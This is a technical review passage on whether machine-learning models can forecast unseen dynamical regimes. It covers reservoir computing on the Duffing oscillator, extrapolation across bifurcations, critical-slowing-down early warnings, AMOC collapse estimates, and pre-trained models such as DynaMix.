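| | Göring and colleagues | Norton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training trajectories | 4, each 40 time units long | 10, each 5 time units long |
| Nodes | 500 | 75 |
| Observations before each forecast | 1 | 10 |
| Noise added to the training inputs | None | 0.001% of their typical size |
| Penalty on large read-out weights | None | Very small |

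The short warm-up may explain part of the reservoirs' failure, but it can't explain all of it. A reservoir's state depends on past inputs, and a single observation leaves it far from the states it passed through in training. In Norton's reservoir, the influence of the initial state shrinks to roughly 0.4 of its size at each step, so about a ten-thousandth remains after ten observations. However, Göring's reservoirs predicted both attractors accurately when trained on both basins, even though they also started from a single observation. The neural differential equation also failed, and it needs no warm-up.

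The choice of training trajectories seems more important. Göring's trajectories were eight times as long as Norton's, but most of their 16,000 data points describe a ball almost at rest, while Norton's 5,000 points come mainly from balls still moving fast. Göring's test grid also covers a smaller area of state space, 40 compared with 64 for the ±4 square in which Norton's reservoir failed. If Göring and colleagues drew their training trajectories from a similar region, which seems likely, the two results largely agree.

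This would also explain why extra data from the first basin didn't help Göring's recurrent network. Norton and colleagues likewise found that more trajectories help little if they all start close to the attractors.

The penalty on large weights in ridge regression may matter too. Norton and colleagues suggest that it gives reservoirs a useful bias. When many sets of read-out weights fit equally well, the standard formula selects the smallest weights, which tends to produce simpler behaviour. Their Duffing reservoir had 75 weights per output and nearly 5,000 training points, so there were not many perfect fits to choose from. However, the nodes respond to the same few variables and their activities are highly correlated, which leaves some combinations of weights almost undetermined. Even a tiny penalty strongly affects these combinations. Göring's reservoirs had no penalty or added noise to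 keep such weights small.

Reservoirs also avoid the gradual forgetting that Göring and colleagues observed, because they aren't trained through a long series of small steps. It is unclear whether wide-ranging trajectories would be enough for a recurrent network or a neural differential equation to predict an unseen basin. Training Göring's models on Norton's trajectories would be a simple test, but no one seems to have published it.

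### How much symmetry helps

The Duffing basins are mirror images, so a reservoir with the same symmetry could predict the unseen basin by mirroring the one it had learned. A reservoir whose nodes have no constant inputs has this symmetry automatically, because reversing the signs of all inputs and node activities reverses the sign of every output. Norton and colleagues broke the symmetry by giving each node a random constant input.

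The failure at ±4 is further evidence against copying. A mirror-symmetric model that had learned the left-hand attractor at −3.16 would have placed the right-hand one at 3.16, however narrow the range of training data. The reservoir instead produced a false attractor at 1.11, which shows that it was extrapolating. It also learned the pendulum's three attractors with different accuracy, although they are identical up to rotation.

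Symmetry may still have made the task easier indirectly, because it ensures that the unseen valley is no more complicated than the observed one. The torus in Röhm's experiment shows that reservoirs can sometimes infer an attractor that isn't a copy of an observed one, but that system also has a mirror symmetry. A better test would be a Duffing system with one valley deeper and narrower than the other, or the neuron with its resting and spiking basins. There appears to be no published test of Norton's method on such a system.

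The closest recent work concerns a system without such a symmetry and addresses a different question. Zaman, Khan and de Jong (2026), in *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing*, studied three equations that have a chaotic attractor and no equilibria. Their reservoirs, networks of coupled oscillators, often reproduced the attractor but could also contain equilibria that the true system lacks. In one case, adding trajectories that were still approaching the attractor to the training data moved the false equilibrium but didn't remove it. They then changed the equation of one oscillator so that the reservoir could have no equilibrium, whatever its read-out weights, and this version performed best. Wide-ranging data worked very well for the Duffing system but may therefore not be enough for other systems.

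### Why the theorem still holds

Theorem 4.2 states that some models fit the training basin perfectly and fail elsewhere, which is compatible with Norton's successful model. The reservoir with the false attractor at 1.11 is a practical example of such a failure, since it came from the same method and differed only in its training data.

A small change to the Duffing system shows that the training data for Norton's reservoir did not determine how the ball behaves in the unseen basin. Suppose that, within a distance of 1 of the right-hand valley floor in state space, friction smoothly reverses and speeds the ball up. The ball can then no longer come to rest there. It can't escape over the hump either, because it still loses energy farther out, so it ends up oscillating for ever. Every state in the altered patch has negative energy, so no trajectory from the left-hand basin passes through it.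 The ten training trajectories would therefore be the same, and so would the trained reservoir, which would still predict that the ball comes to rest.

Norton and colleagues accept this limit and agree that any successful prediction needs some bias. Their reservoir's bias towards simple continuations suits the Duffing system, where the same cubic law holds everywhere. That bias would be wrong for a neuron whose spiking depends on ion channels that stay closed at rest, unless the training data included voltages high enough to open them.

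## Predicting across a bifurcation from a control parameter

An unseen regime can also lie beyond a critical value of a control parameter. Suppose a learner has recordings from several parameter values, all on one side of the critical value. The usual strategy is to learn how the law changes with the parameter and assume that the trend continues on the other side.

A forecast across a bifurcation depends both on how the dynamics change with the control parameter and on which states the training data cover. In the equation dx/dt = px − x³, the cubic term is negligible near x = 0, so a small displacement grows at the rate p, or shrinks if p is negative. A learner that measures this rate at p = −1, −0.8 and −0.6 can extend the line and predict that the equilibrium at x = 0 becomes unstable at p = 0. To predict the new stable states at ±√p, it also needs trajectories that start well away from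 0, because the location of those states depends on the cubic term, which is only 0.001 at x = 0.1 but 1 at x = 1.

### Giving the model the parameter's value

In *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse*, Kong, Fan and colleagues (2020) added the control parameter to a reservoir computer as an extra input. Every node receives a constant signal that depends on the parameter's value. They trained the read-out on recordings made at three parameter values, all in the normal regime. To make a forecast, they set the extra input to a new value.

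Their systems undergo a crisis, in which a chaotic attractor collides with the boundary of its own basin and disappears. Beyond the critical value, the motion stays chaotic for a while (transient chaos) and then escapes. In a model food chain, this escape means that a species suddenly dies out.

| System | Training values | True critical value | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ikeda map (laser pulse in an optical cavity) | 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 | 1.0027 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
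| Food chain with three species | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.99976 | 0.9997 ± 0.0004 |

The predictions are averages over 1,000 reservoirs for the Ikeda map and 500 for the food chain, because single reservoirs made large errors. In both cases the critical value lay about one step beyond the last training value, and Kong and colleagues expect the error to grow with that distance. The method doesn't need a library of terms, which helps here because both systems have infinitely many terms when written as power series.

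The reservoirs also predicted how long the food chain survives just past the crisis, with an average of 1,350 time units against a true value of 1,330. Kong and colleagues measured survival at 0.0002 beyond the critical value, apparently using the reservoirs' own critical value for the reservoirs and the true one for the food chain. This makes the comparison somewhat generous, because it leaves out the error in locating the crisis, which can be larger than 0.0002.

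Chaos probably makes this task easier. Before the crisis, the trajectory covers the whole attractor, and just after it, the trajectory visits nearly the same states until it escapes, so the reservoir has to extrapolate mainly in the parameter. A reservoir can diverge for purely numerical reasons, which is easy to mistake for a collapse. The software package *RC Prediction* (2026) includes criteria for telling the two apart.

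van Tegelen, van Voorn and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Learning and Extrapolating System Dynamics Across Bifurcations*, gave the parameter to a neural differential equation instead. On the Lorenz system, they used 16 recordings from eight values of the coefficient ρ (the one that is 28 in the standard settings), all in the range where trajectories settle on one of two equilibria. The model predicted chaos at close to the right value, about 24.74, though its chaotic trajectories didn't match the true ones exactly.

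They also tried the opposite direction on the Rössler system, another standard chaotic system. After training only on chaotic data, the model predicted the limit cycles that occur at lower parameter values, but it placed the bifurcations between them slightly wrong and predicted one that doesn't exist. For a predator–prey system, they penalised any change in the vector field that would let an extinct population reappear, and this prior knowledge improved predictions at unseen parameter values.

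### Recordings from a drifting system

These methods require the parameter's value for every recording. *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics* (Patel and Ott, 2022) replaces it with a signal that rises steadily with time. The reservoir learns from a single recording how the dynamics change over time, so its forecast is useful only if the drift continues in the same way. Trede and colleagues object that one can't use such a model to explore parameter values independently of time.

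In Patel and Ott's main test, ρ in the Lorenz system drifts upward past a critical value near 166, where a periodic orbit gives way to chaos.

| ρ before the forecast starts | Random forcing | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from about 154 to 162 | None | Chaos, somewhat too late |
| Rises from about 165.5 to 165.6 | None | Periodic for ever |
| Rises from about 165.5 to 165.6 | Up to 0.03 in each equation | Chaos |

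The forecast from the second recording fails, even though that recording ends much closer to the critical value than the first. In the first recording, the orbit moves as ρ changes and sweeps out a band in state space. In the second, the orbit hardly moves, so the reservoir is trained on data from little more than a closed curve. Random forcing helps, as it did in Röhm's experiments, by pushing the state off the curve.

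Two other systems gave similar results. In a drifting version of the Ikeda map, a small chaotic attractor suddenly expands into a larger one. Patel and Ott could reliably predict the motion after this expansion only if noise had caused a few brief excursions into the larger region during training. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of chaotic waves, the reservoir trained without noise predicted a transition but got the motion after it wrong. A small amount of noise in the system corrected this.

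The method failed on the Lorenz transition near a parameter value of 24.74, which van Tegelen's model predicted. At this transition, an unstable cycle shrinks onto a stable equilibrium, the equilibrium loses its stability, and the trajectory moves to distant states. Patel and Ott got good forecasts only by combining the reservoir with equations too inaccurate to be useful on their own. They suggest that forecasts from data alone will usually work only when the transition is not hysteretic, meaning that it would be undone at the same parameter value if the parameter change were reversed.

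Van Tegelen's result suggests a different explanation. Patel and Ott trained on a trajectory that followed a slowly moving equilibrium and contained almost no information about distant states, while van Tegelen and colleagues trained on trajectories that started away from the equilibria and then settled. The obstacle may therefore be a lack of data on distant states, which is more likely with hysteresis because the system jumps so far.

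### Inferring the parameter from the recordings

Sometimes nobody knows the parameter's value, or even which parameter differs between recordings. Brenner, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Hierarchical Dynamical Systems Models from Time Series Data*, train one model on many related systems. Each system j has its own short list of numbers, its latent features l⁽ʲ⁾, and a shared linear map turns these features into the weights of a recurrent network. Training adjusts the features and the shared map together, so the features have to account for whatever distinguishes the systems.

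Sharing data in this way helped a lot with short recordings. On 64 versions of the Lorenz system, with 1,000 time steps from each, the divergence between the true and predicted distributions in state space was 0.39, compared with 1.82 for networks trained separately. When only ρ varied and each system had one feature, that feature was an almost linear function of ρ, although the model never received ρ.

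This suggests trying to reach new regimes by changing the feature and seeing what the model does. But Brenner and colleagues needed a recording from each new system to find its feature. They trained on nine values of ρ between 28 and 80, then took 100 time steps from a new system and adjusted only its feature, which took about six seconds on a laptop processor. This also worked for some values of ρ outside the training range. Adjusting only the feature takes far less computation than retraining the whole network, but someone who wants a warning before a tipping point has no recording from beyond it to fit the feature to.

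In *Context-Informed Neural ODEs Unexpectedly Identify Broken Symmetries*, Huh, Jeong and Alam (2025) studied an oscillator that behaves like a frictionless ball in a landscape with one valley when its parameter μ is negative and two when μ is positive. They trained a neural differential equation with system-specific features on small swings at negative μ only. The model predicted two valleys at μ = 0.1 and 0.5, but at μ = 1.5 it predicted only a saddle, with no valleys.

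Huh and colleagues explain the success with the Poincaré index, which is the number of full turns the arrows of a vector field make over one trip around a closed loop in the plane. The index is +1 around a centre, an equilibrium that nearby trajectories circle, and −1 around a saddle. The arrows along a closed orbit are tangent to it and make exactly one turn, so the indices of all equilibria inside must add up to +1. In the training data, the restoring force at the origin weakens as μ rises, and extending this trend turns the centre into a saddle. If the model still has a closed orbit further out, the indices of the other equilibria inside it must add up to +2, most simply through two new centres. Above μ ≈ 1, the model's outer orbits break up and the constraint no longer applies.

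The index requires other equilibria to exist but doesn't determine where they are. Huh and colleagues also found that a model can predict a second valley that the true system lacks. Their remedy is to penalise models with the wrong total index during training, which requires knowing the correct index.

### Three sources of error outside the training range

Trede and colleagues examine why models with latent features break down beyond the training range. In the simplest version, the model is

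dz/dt = Wψ(z) + h, with W = W_c + l·W_v and h = h_c + l·h_v,

where z is the model's state, ψ is a fixed nonlinear function and l is the feature. All systems share W_c, W_v, h_c and h_v. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of the vector field, and its eigenvalues at an equilibrium are the rates at which small displacements grow or shrink.

The first source of error is a spurious dependence on the parameter, which can grow until the model predicts a false bifurcation, as in the earlier example. In the Lorenz system, ρ appears in only one of the Jacobian's nine entries, but the model's feature can affect all nine. The proof uses the Bauer–Fike theorem, which gives an upper limit on how far an error in a matrix can move its eigenvalues, so the growth rates may drift but don't have to.

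To reduce this error, Trede and colleagues add the sum of the absolute values of the feature-dependent weights to the training loss, which pushes most of those weights toward zero. They also limit the rank of the matrix that contains these weights. They leave the shared weights, which don't depend on the feature, unrestricted.

The second source is that one feature controls both the position of an equilibrium and the growth rates around it. For example, dx/dt = p − x³ has an equilibrium at p^(1/3), where the growth rate is −3p^(2/3). A one-variable model with ψ(z) = z for positive z can match this rate at every p if W = −l and l = 3p^(2/3). Its equilibrium is then at h_v + h_c/l. Setting h_v = 7/3 and h_c = −4 gives the correct equilibrium at p = 1 and p = 8, but no values of h_v and h_c give the correct equilibrium at every p.

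| p | True equilibrium | Model with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 64 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.32 |

The model's equilibrium cannot exceed 7/3, however large p becomes. Feature splitting fixes this by using one feature, l_dyn, to control only the weights that affect growth rates, and another, l_pos, to control only those that shift the whole vector field by a constant. In the example, W = −l_dyn and h = l_pos, so setting l_dyn = 3p^(2/3) and l_pos = 3p gives the correct equilibrium and growth rate at every p. Two ordinary features would also allow this, but both would affect every weight, and the first source of error would return.

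Theorem 1 in the paper generalises the example to the claim that if position and growth rates scale as different powers of p, a one-feature model can't match both as p grows. This claim is too broad, because the proof for functions like the one above inverts the matrix W_v and so assumes that the feature affects growth rates in every direction. For example, the system dx/dt = p − x has an equilibrium at p and a constant growth rate of −1, and a one-feature model with W_v = 0 reproduces it exactly for positive p. The theorem describes what goes wrong when training leaves W_v dense, which seems to be common in practice.

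The third source affects only models that move in discrete time steps, such as recurrent networks. If a small displacement grows at the rate J₀ + pJ₁, then a time step Δt multiplies it by

e^((J₀ + pJ₁)Δt) = 1 + (J₀ + pJ₁)Δt + ½(J₀ + pJ₁)²Δt² + …

A network whose growth factor depends linearly on its feature can reproduce the constant and linear terms of this expression, but generally not the p² term. Neural differential equations avoid this problem because they model the continuous law directly.

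Trede and colleagues turn this into a formula for how far a model can safely extrapolate. With one variable, suppose the learned growth factor is 0.95 + 0.02l. Subtracting 1 gives −0.05 + 0.02l, and half the square of this estimates the missing term. For a tolerance of 0.005, the condition is

½(−0.05 + 0.02l)² ≤ 0.005, which gives −2.5 ≤ l ≤ 7.5.

At l = 7.5, the model's factor is 1.1 and the exact factor is e^0.1 ≈ 1.105, so the error is about 0.005, as intended. At l = 20, the error is about 0.07.

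The formula is less informative than the phrase "reliable extrapolation range" suggests. Wherever the training data lie, the interval is centred on l = 2.5, where displacements neither grow nor shrink. In effect, it shows where the time step is short enough for the system's growth rates. A model can still fail well inside the interval because of either of the other two errors.

The published experiments don't test the formula either. In the Lorenz system, ρ appears in only one off-diagonal entry of the Jacobian, so J₁² = 0 and the p² term at order Δt² vanishes. In the other test system, the parameter doesn't appear in the Jacobian at all.

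### The Lorenz and Selkov tests

For the Lorenz test, Trede and colleagues trained models on 16 values of ρ between 5 and 22.5, where every trajectory eventually settles on one of two equilibria. They compared true and predicted long-run behaviour for ρ up to 35, using the distribution of local maxima and minima of x. Neural differential equations without the sparsity and rank constraints performed well inside the training range but failed at the transition to chaos, while the constrained models remained accurate far beyond it. Recurrent networks showed the same contrast. At ρ = 29, the constrained network was correctly chaotic, while the unconstrained one settled on an equilibrium.

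The second test used the Selkov system, a model of oscillations in the breakdown of sugar by cells:

dx/dt = −x + ay + x²y

dy/dt = b − ay − x²y, with a = 0.1.

The training values of b ranged from 0.8 to 1.1, where the system settles to an equilibrium. As b falls, a limit cycle appears and later disappears. Models with feature splitting predicted both changes and were considerably more accurate than models with one or two ordinary features.

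The location of the bifurcations puts this result in perspective. The equilibrium is at x = b, y = b/(a + b²), and the sum of its two growth rates is

2b²/(a + b²) − 1 − (a + b²).

This sum is zero at b ≈ 0.79 and b ≈ 0.42, so the cycle begins only 0.01 below the training range. At b = 0.8, swings around the equilibrium already shrink by just half a percent per time unit, which makes the onset easy to anticipate. Predicting the end of the cycle is much more impressive, because it lies 0.38 below a training range that is only 0.3 wide.

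Each remedy helped most on the system whose structure it matches. In the Selkov system, b is a constant added to one equation, which is the kind of change l_pos produces. Adding the sparsity constraint brought no consistent further gain. In the Lorenz system, ρ multiplies one variable in one equation. Splitting alone wasn't enough there, and combining both remedies gave the lowest error. A system with a less convenient structure, such as one whose parameter affects many terms at once, would be a harder test.

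The Lorenz training data may also contain more of the new regime than the description suggests. Above ρ ≈ 13.9, a Lorenz trajectory can wander chaotically between the two wings before it settles, and these transients last longer as ρ approaches 24.06. At that value a chaotic attractor appears alongside the two stable equilibria, which lose their stability at 24.74. (The main text of the paper gives the second value as the transition to chaos and the appendix gives the first.)

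Eight of the 16 training values lie above 13.9. Each has ten trajectories of 50 time units from widely spread random starting states, so the data very probably include transient chaos. The models therefore probably didn't have to infer the shape of chaotic motion from equilibria alone, which Trede and colleagues don't discuss. The models still had to predict that the chaos becomes permanent, and the remedies helped, since the unconstrained models failed with the same data. Training only on values below 13.9 would show how much the transient chaos contributes.

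### What the method assumes

Trede and colleagues accurately describe their method as zero-shot, meaning that it uses no data from the new regime. They also say that it has no strong structural priors or special data requirements, but this claim needs qualification, starting with the control parameter.

They write that extrapolation becomes feasible "without explicit knowledge of the true control parameters". Training works without them, but the forecasts in the paper use them. According to an appendix, after training they plot each learned feature against the true parameter values and fit a curve, which they use to predict the feature at an unseen value. The curve is a power law, a power law that changes sign, or a parabola, chosen by cross-validation on the training systems. The power-law exponents are restricted to between 0.5 and 1.5.

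The method therefore uses much the same information as Kong's reservoir, but at a later stage. Without the true values, a researcher could still vary a single feature and discover that a new regime exists, but couldn't tell at which parameter value it begins. Feature splitting makes this harder, because the researcher would also need to know which values of l_dyn and l_pos belong together.

The most important structural assumption is that the equations are affine in the parameter, which rules out the earlier patched version of dx/dt = px − x³ that never bifurcates. Trede and colleagues note that the assumption covers more cases than it seems to. If only p² appears, one can treat p² as the parameter. If both p and p² appear, each needs its own feature, and the extra freedom can again cause errors outside the training range.

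Whether the affine assumption holds can depend on which property of a system changes. In a typical neuron model, the maximum conductance of an ion channel multiplies one term, so a drug that blocks channels would fit the assumption. A drug that shifts their activation voltage would not, because the voltage at which half the channels open sits inside an S-shaped function. Researchers can check for linearity within the training range if they have at least three parameter values, but the dependence may still change outside that range.

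These assumptions are nevertheless much weaker than assuming a correct library of terms. Neither sparsity nor feature splitting specifies which terms the equations contain, and both can be added to neural differential equations as well as recurrent networks. The data requirements are heavier. The Lorenz test used 160 trajectories from 16 known settings, with starting states spread across the region that the chaotic attractor later occupies. A laboratory experiment might provide such data, but a climate record contains only one trajectory.

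### Slow change as a further assumption

For a single record, separation of time scales can partly replace the missing settings. Suppose some variables change quickly and others slowly:

dx/dt = f(x, y), dy/dt = ε·g(x, y), with ε small.

Over a short stretch of the record, y is almost constant and acts as a control parameter for x, so one long recording behaves like many short ones at different parameter values. Brenner and colleagues let ρ drift slowly from 28 to 68 in a simulated Lorenz system and allowed the feature to vary with time. The feature tracked the drift almost perfectly.

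The separation of timescales tends to break down near a bifurcation. In dx/dt = px − x³, a small displacement from 0 takes about 1/|p| time units to shrink by a factor of e when p is negative. If p rises by 0.001 per time unit, it changes by 0.002 in that time when it starts at −0.5, but by 0.1 when it starts at −0.01, which takes it well past the critical value of 0. The state also stays near 0 for a while after p becomes positive, so the visible transition comes late. Rate-induced tipping is caused by how fast the parameter changes, so treating the parameter as constant leaves out the cause. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) cites work in which deep learning models predicted this kind of tipping.

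Slow variables can also bring the fast ones into regimes they would otherwise never reach. Durstewitz and colleagues trained a piecewise-linear recurrent network on a simulated neuron firing in bursts, which are groups of spikes separated by pauses. The network correctly predicted that the neuron would switch to continuous spiking as a parameter drifted. In many bursting neurons, a slow variable repeatedly moves the fast ones from rest into spiking and back, so a recording of bursts already contains both rest and spiking, unlike a recording of a neuron that stayed at rest.

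## Knowledge borrowed from other systems

A recording of a resting neuron contains no spikes, but many other systems, real or simulated, have gone through changes comparable to the onset of spiking, and a learner can try to use what these systems have in common. Some of this knowledge comes from bifurcation theory, which describes how very different systems behave alike near a critical parameter value. Another source is pre-training, in which researchers train a single model on many systems and hope that the regularities it learns also hold for a new one.

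### Normal forms and critical slowing down

Close to a bifurcation, most of a system's variables settle quickly and only one or two stay slow. The slow motion is then topologically equivalent to that of a simple standard equation, the normal form. When a single parameter changes, only a few normal forms are common, and most work on early warning uses three of them:

- fold: dx/dt = μ − x²
- transcritical: dx/dt = μx − x²
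- Hopf: dr/dt = μr − r³, dθ/dt = 1

The fold and the Hopf bifurcation are familiar from earlier examples. At a transcritical bifurcation, two equilibria meet and exchange stability.

For positive μ, the fold equation has a stable equilibrium at x = √μ. A small displacement u from it obeys du/dt = −2√μ·u − u², which is approximately −αu with α = 2√μ. As μ falls toward zero, the return rate α also falls and the system takes longer to recover from a disturbance, an effect known as critical slowing down.

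Random noise makes the slowing visible in a recording. Suppose noise adds σ² to the variance of u per unit time. The pull toward the equilibrium shrinks u at the rate α, and so its variance at the rate 2α. The two effects balance when the variance is σ²/(2α). The same pull shrinks a displacement by the factor e^(−αΔt) between measurements a time Δt apart, so this factor is the correlation between successive measurements, or autocorrelation.

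| μ | Return rate α | Variance, relative to μ = 1 | Autocorrelation for Δt = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.82 |

An analyst can calculate both quantities in a moving window without knowing the system's equations. A steady rise in both is the classic early-warning signal.

Turning the signal into a date also requires knowing which type of bifurcation is approaching. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) explain in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that, if the control parameter changes steadily, the return rate α falls linearly before a Hopf bifurcation, while α² falls linearly before a fold. Suppose the return rate drops from 1.0 to 0.8 in ten years. Extending α² to zero predicts a fold about 18 years later, but extending α predicts a Hopf bifurcation 40 years later. Both extrapolations fail if the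 forcing changes speed or direction, or if a different part of the system starts to lose stability first.

### Why the signal does not reveal the next regime

The normal form describes only the neighbourhood of the old equilibrium. The earlier example dx/dt = x − x³ + p has a fold at x ≈ −0.58 and p ≈ 0.385. Writing u for the distance from that point turns the law into

du/dt = (p − 0.385) + √3·u² − u³.

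The normal form keeps the first two terms, so past the fold its state goes to infinity. In the full law, the −u³ term stops the state at u = √3, which is the upper attractor at x ≈ 1.15. If that term were −u³/10, the system would slow down in almost the same way before the fold but would end up ten times as far away, at u ≈ 17.3. A record of small fluctuations around the old equilibrium contains almost no information about this term.

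Real systems may also have several alternative stable states. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, points to ice-sheet simulations in which Greenland has four, including one that keeps only the northern ice and one that keeps only the southern. Slowing down could precede a move to any of them. Lohmann describes this as a catch-22. The signal is attractive because it needs no model of the system, but a model is needed to tell whether a major collapse or a minor rearrangement will follow.

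The signal can also fail to appear. Noise- and rate-induced tipping can occur without a loss of stability, and Du Plessis and colleagues list several conditions for the signal to appear even before a bifurcation: the system must pass through the bifurcation slowly, the noise must be weak and simple, the data must be plentiful enough to estimate return rates, and the forcing must have a consistent trend in a range where the normal form is already accurate. In a simulated fold that Lohmann forced fairly quickly, variance and autocorrelation rose sharply only long after the parameter had passed its critical value. Conversely, slowing down can precede harmless, reversible changes, causing false alarms.

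### A classifier trained on simulated bifurcations

As a system nears a bifurcation, it recovers more slowly and noise pushes it farther from equilibrium, where the terms that distinguish a fold from a Hopf or transcritical bifurcation begin to matter. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to detect the effects of these terms. They generated random two-variable systems with polynomial terms up to the third degree, simulated each as it approached a bifurcation, and kept only the data from before the bifurcation. The network learned to classify each series as fold, Hopf, transcritical or no bifurcation.

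On held-out simulations, the network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 88% for series of 1,500 points and 84% for series of 500. The group then tested the network on three models and three real datasets that it had not trained on, including ancient climate records and measurements from a heated tube that begins to hum. The network detected coming transitions much better than variance or autocorrelation in six of eight comparisons and usually classified their type correctly. In one of the other two, which used the number of infected people in an epidemic model, all the methods did little better than guessing.

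Identifying the bifurcation type only slightly narrows down what comes next. A Hopf bifurcation leads to oscillations, which may start small and grow smoothly or appear abruptly at full size, but the network has one class for both. After a fold, the new state still depends on terms like the −u³/10 above.

In *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023) extended the idea with a classifier for five bifurcations of systems that move in discrete steps. In *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025) trained a network to predict when tipping will occur. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that deep-learning classifiers remain prone to false alarms on systems unlike their training set. Some classifiers output a 100% probability of tipping well in advance, which is hard to interpret when the outcome still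 depends on future forcing.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. It also carries salt, which keeps the circulation going by making the northern water dense enough to sink. Meltwater and rain dilute the salt, which weakens the circulation, so it brings less salt north. This feedback could give the circulation a second, collapsed state.

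Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, therefore used a substitute that goes back to 1870. They took the sea surface temperature south of Greenland and subtracted twice the global average, to remove the effect of global warming. They then assumed that the circulation is approaching a fold,

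dx = −(A(x − m)² + λ)dt + noise,

where A and m are constants and the control parameter λ rises to zero in a straight line. The return rate is α = 2√(A|λ|) and the variance is σ²/(2α), so

A|λ| = (σ²/(4 × variance))².

The measured variance gives A|λ| for each period. In the best fit, A|λ| starts at 2.34 per year squared in 1924 and reaches zero in 2057. A statistically more efficient fit of the whole equation gives 2065, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109.

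The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen obtained it by simulating their own fitted equation 1,000 times, so it leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong. They prefer to subtract the global temperature twice because this best matches a reconstruction of the flow from 1957 to 2004. Subtracting it once moves the estimate to 2123, outside the original interval, and gives a new interval of 2075 to 2288.

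The type of bifurcation matters just as much. According to Lohmann, several simple models of the circulation lose stability through a Hopf bifurcation before they reach the fold. On the fitted curve, the return rate falls by almost half between 1924 and 2020. A straight line through those two rates, which is the appropriate shape for a Hopf bifurcation, reaches zero only around 2127. The fitted rates also imply that a disturbance fades within four to seven months. That seems short for a circulation whose slowest changes take place in the deep ocean, so the temperature record may largely reflect processes nearer the surface.

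Even deciding whether a rise in variance or autocorrelation exceeds chance is difficult. A common test compares the trend with those in artificial records that have the same frequencies but scrambled timing. Du Plessis and colleagues cite Ben-Yami and colleagues for the argument that such records can be a poor comparison, particularly when the real data have gaps.

Climate models offer a partial check, because researchers can make the Atlantic circulation collapse in a simulation and look for signals beforehand. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found warnings up to 250 years ahead in one model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, whereas the temperature record covers 150 years. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse in another model in *Physics-based early warning signal shows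 that AMOC is on tipping course*, and the statistical signals depended on which stretch of the run they analysed. In several models, the strength of the circulation shows no early warning.

Van Westen's group prefers indicators tied to the mechanism. The 2024 study uses the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, which reaches a minimum before the simulated collapse. Present-day estimates suggest that the real circulation is heading toward tipping. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) reports that, in a more detailed ocean simulation, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward drift since 1993. These indicators are easier to interpret than variance, but they are not generic, and their value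 depends on how well one model represents the Atlantic.

The forecasts still differ widely. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2026) reports that climate models consistently project a weakening of the circulation until 2100. The circulation does not collapse abruptly this century in any of the models behind the latest IPCC assessment, though the IPCC has lowered its confidence in that finding from high to medium. In some current models, it does collapse within two centuries. A date around 2060 is therefore best read as conditional on the fold assumption, the straight-line forcing and the temperature substitute all being right. Even if they are, the equation has no second attractor, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that the collapse might be only partial.

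### DynaMix and the repetition of context

Pre-training is an attempt to learn a prior from examples, rather than derive it by hand as mathematicians did with normal forms. Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, trained a model called DynaMix on simulations of just 34 chaotic and cyclic systems, each with three variables. To forecast a new system, the user supplies a segment of its time series as context, and the model continues the series without retraining.

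DynaMix contains several small piecewise-linear recurrent networks, called experts. At each step, a gating network compares the current state with the context and assigns a weight to every expert. The next state is the weighted average of the experts' predictions. The model has about 10,000 parameters, while the larger time-series models have millions.

Hemmer and Durstewitz tested DynaMix on 54 systems outside the training set, using 2,000 steps of context, and compared it with pre-trained forecasting models such as Chronos. It reproduced the shape of the attractors and their frequencies significantly better than all of them, and matched the strongest on forecasts ten steps ahead. For the Lorenz system, 500 steps of context were often enough.

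Chronos tends to repeat its context, which looks convincing on a plot but turns chaos into a cycle. Its forecast of the Lorenz system had a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.02, close to the zero of a true cycle. DynaMix's forecast had 0.96, and the real value is about 0.87. Repetition works well when the system is periodic, and both models succeeded in that case. Durstewitz and colleagues found the same contrast with the newer models Chronos-2, Panda and TiRex, whose long forecasts all ended in equilibria or simple cycles.

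DynaMix's advantage on real recordings depends on the measure. Across seven series, including road traffic, weather and brain activity, it reproduced the long-run geometry best in six but had the smallest forecast error in only two, both brain recordings. Its forecast error for traffic was more than twice that of Chronos.

These are strong results for new systems, but they involve no new regime. "Zero-shot" has two meanings here, since DynaMix receives up to 2,000 steps from the regime it has to forecast, whereas Trede's models received nothing from beyond the bifurcation. DynaMix came closest to an unseen region in a test on the two-variable Selkov system, where it forecast well from starting states outside the range of the context. Those states apparently all lead to the same cycle, so the test resembles predicting from new starting states within a known basin of attraction.

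### Physics foundation models under changed conditions

Physics foundation models apply the same idea to fields such as fluids and waves. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* compared five such architectures on eight equations, using three mixtures of training data and 25 combinations of test conditions. It describes the models as "conditional rather than universal generalists". In the hardest combinations, the error was seven to eight times as large as under familiar conditions.

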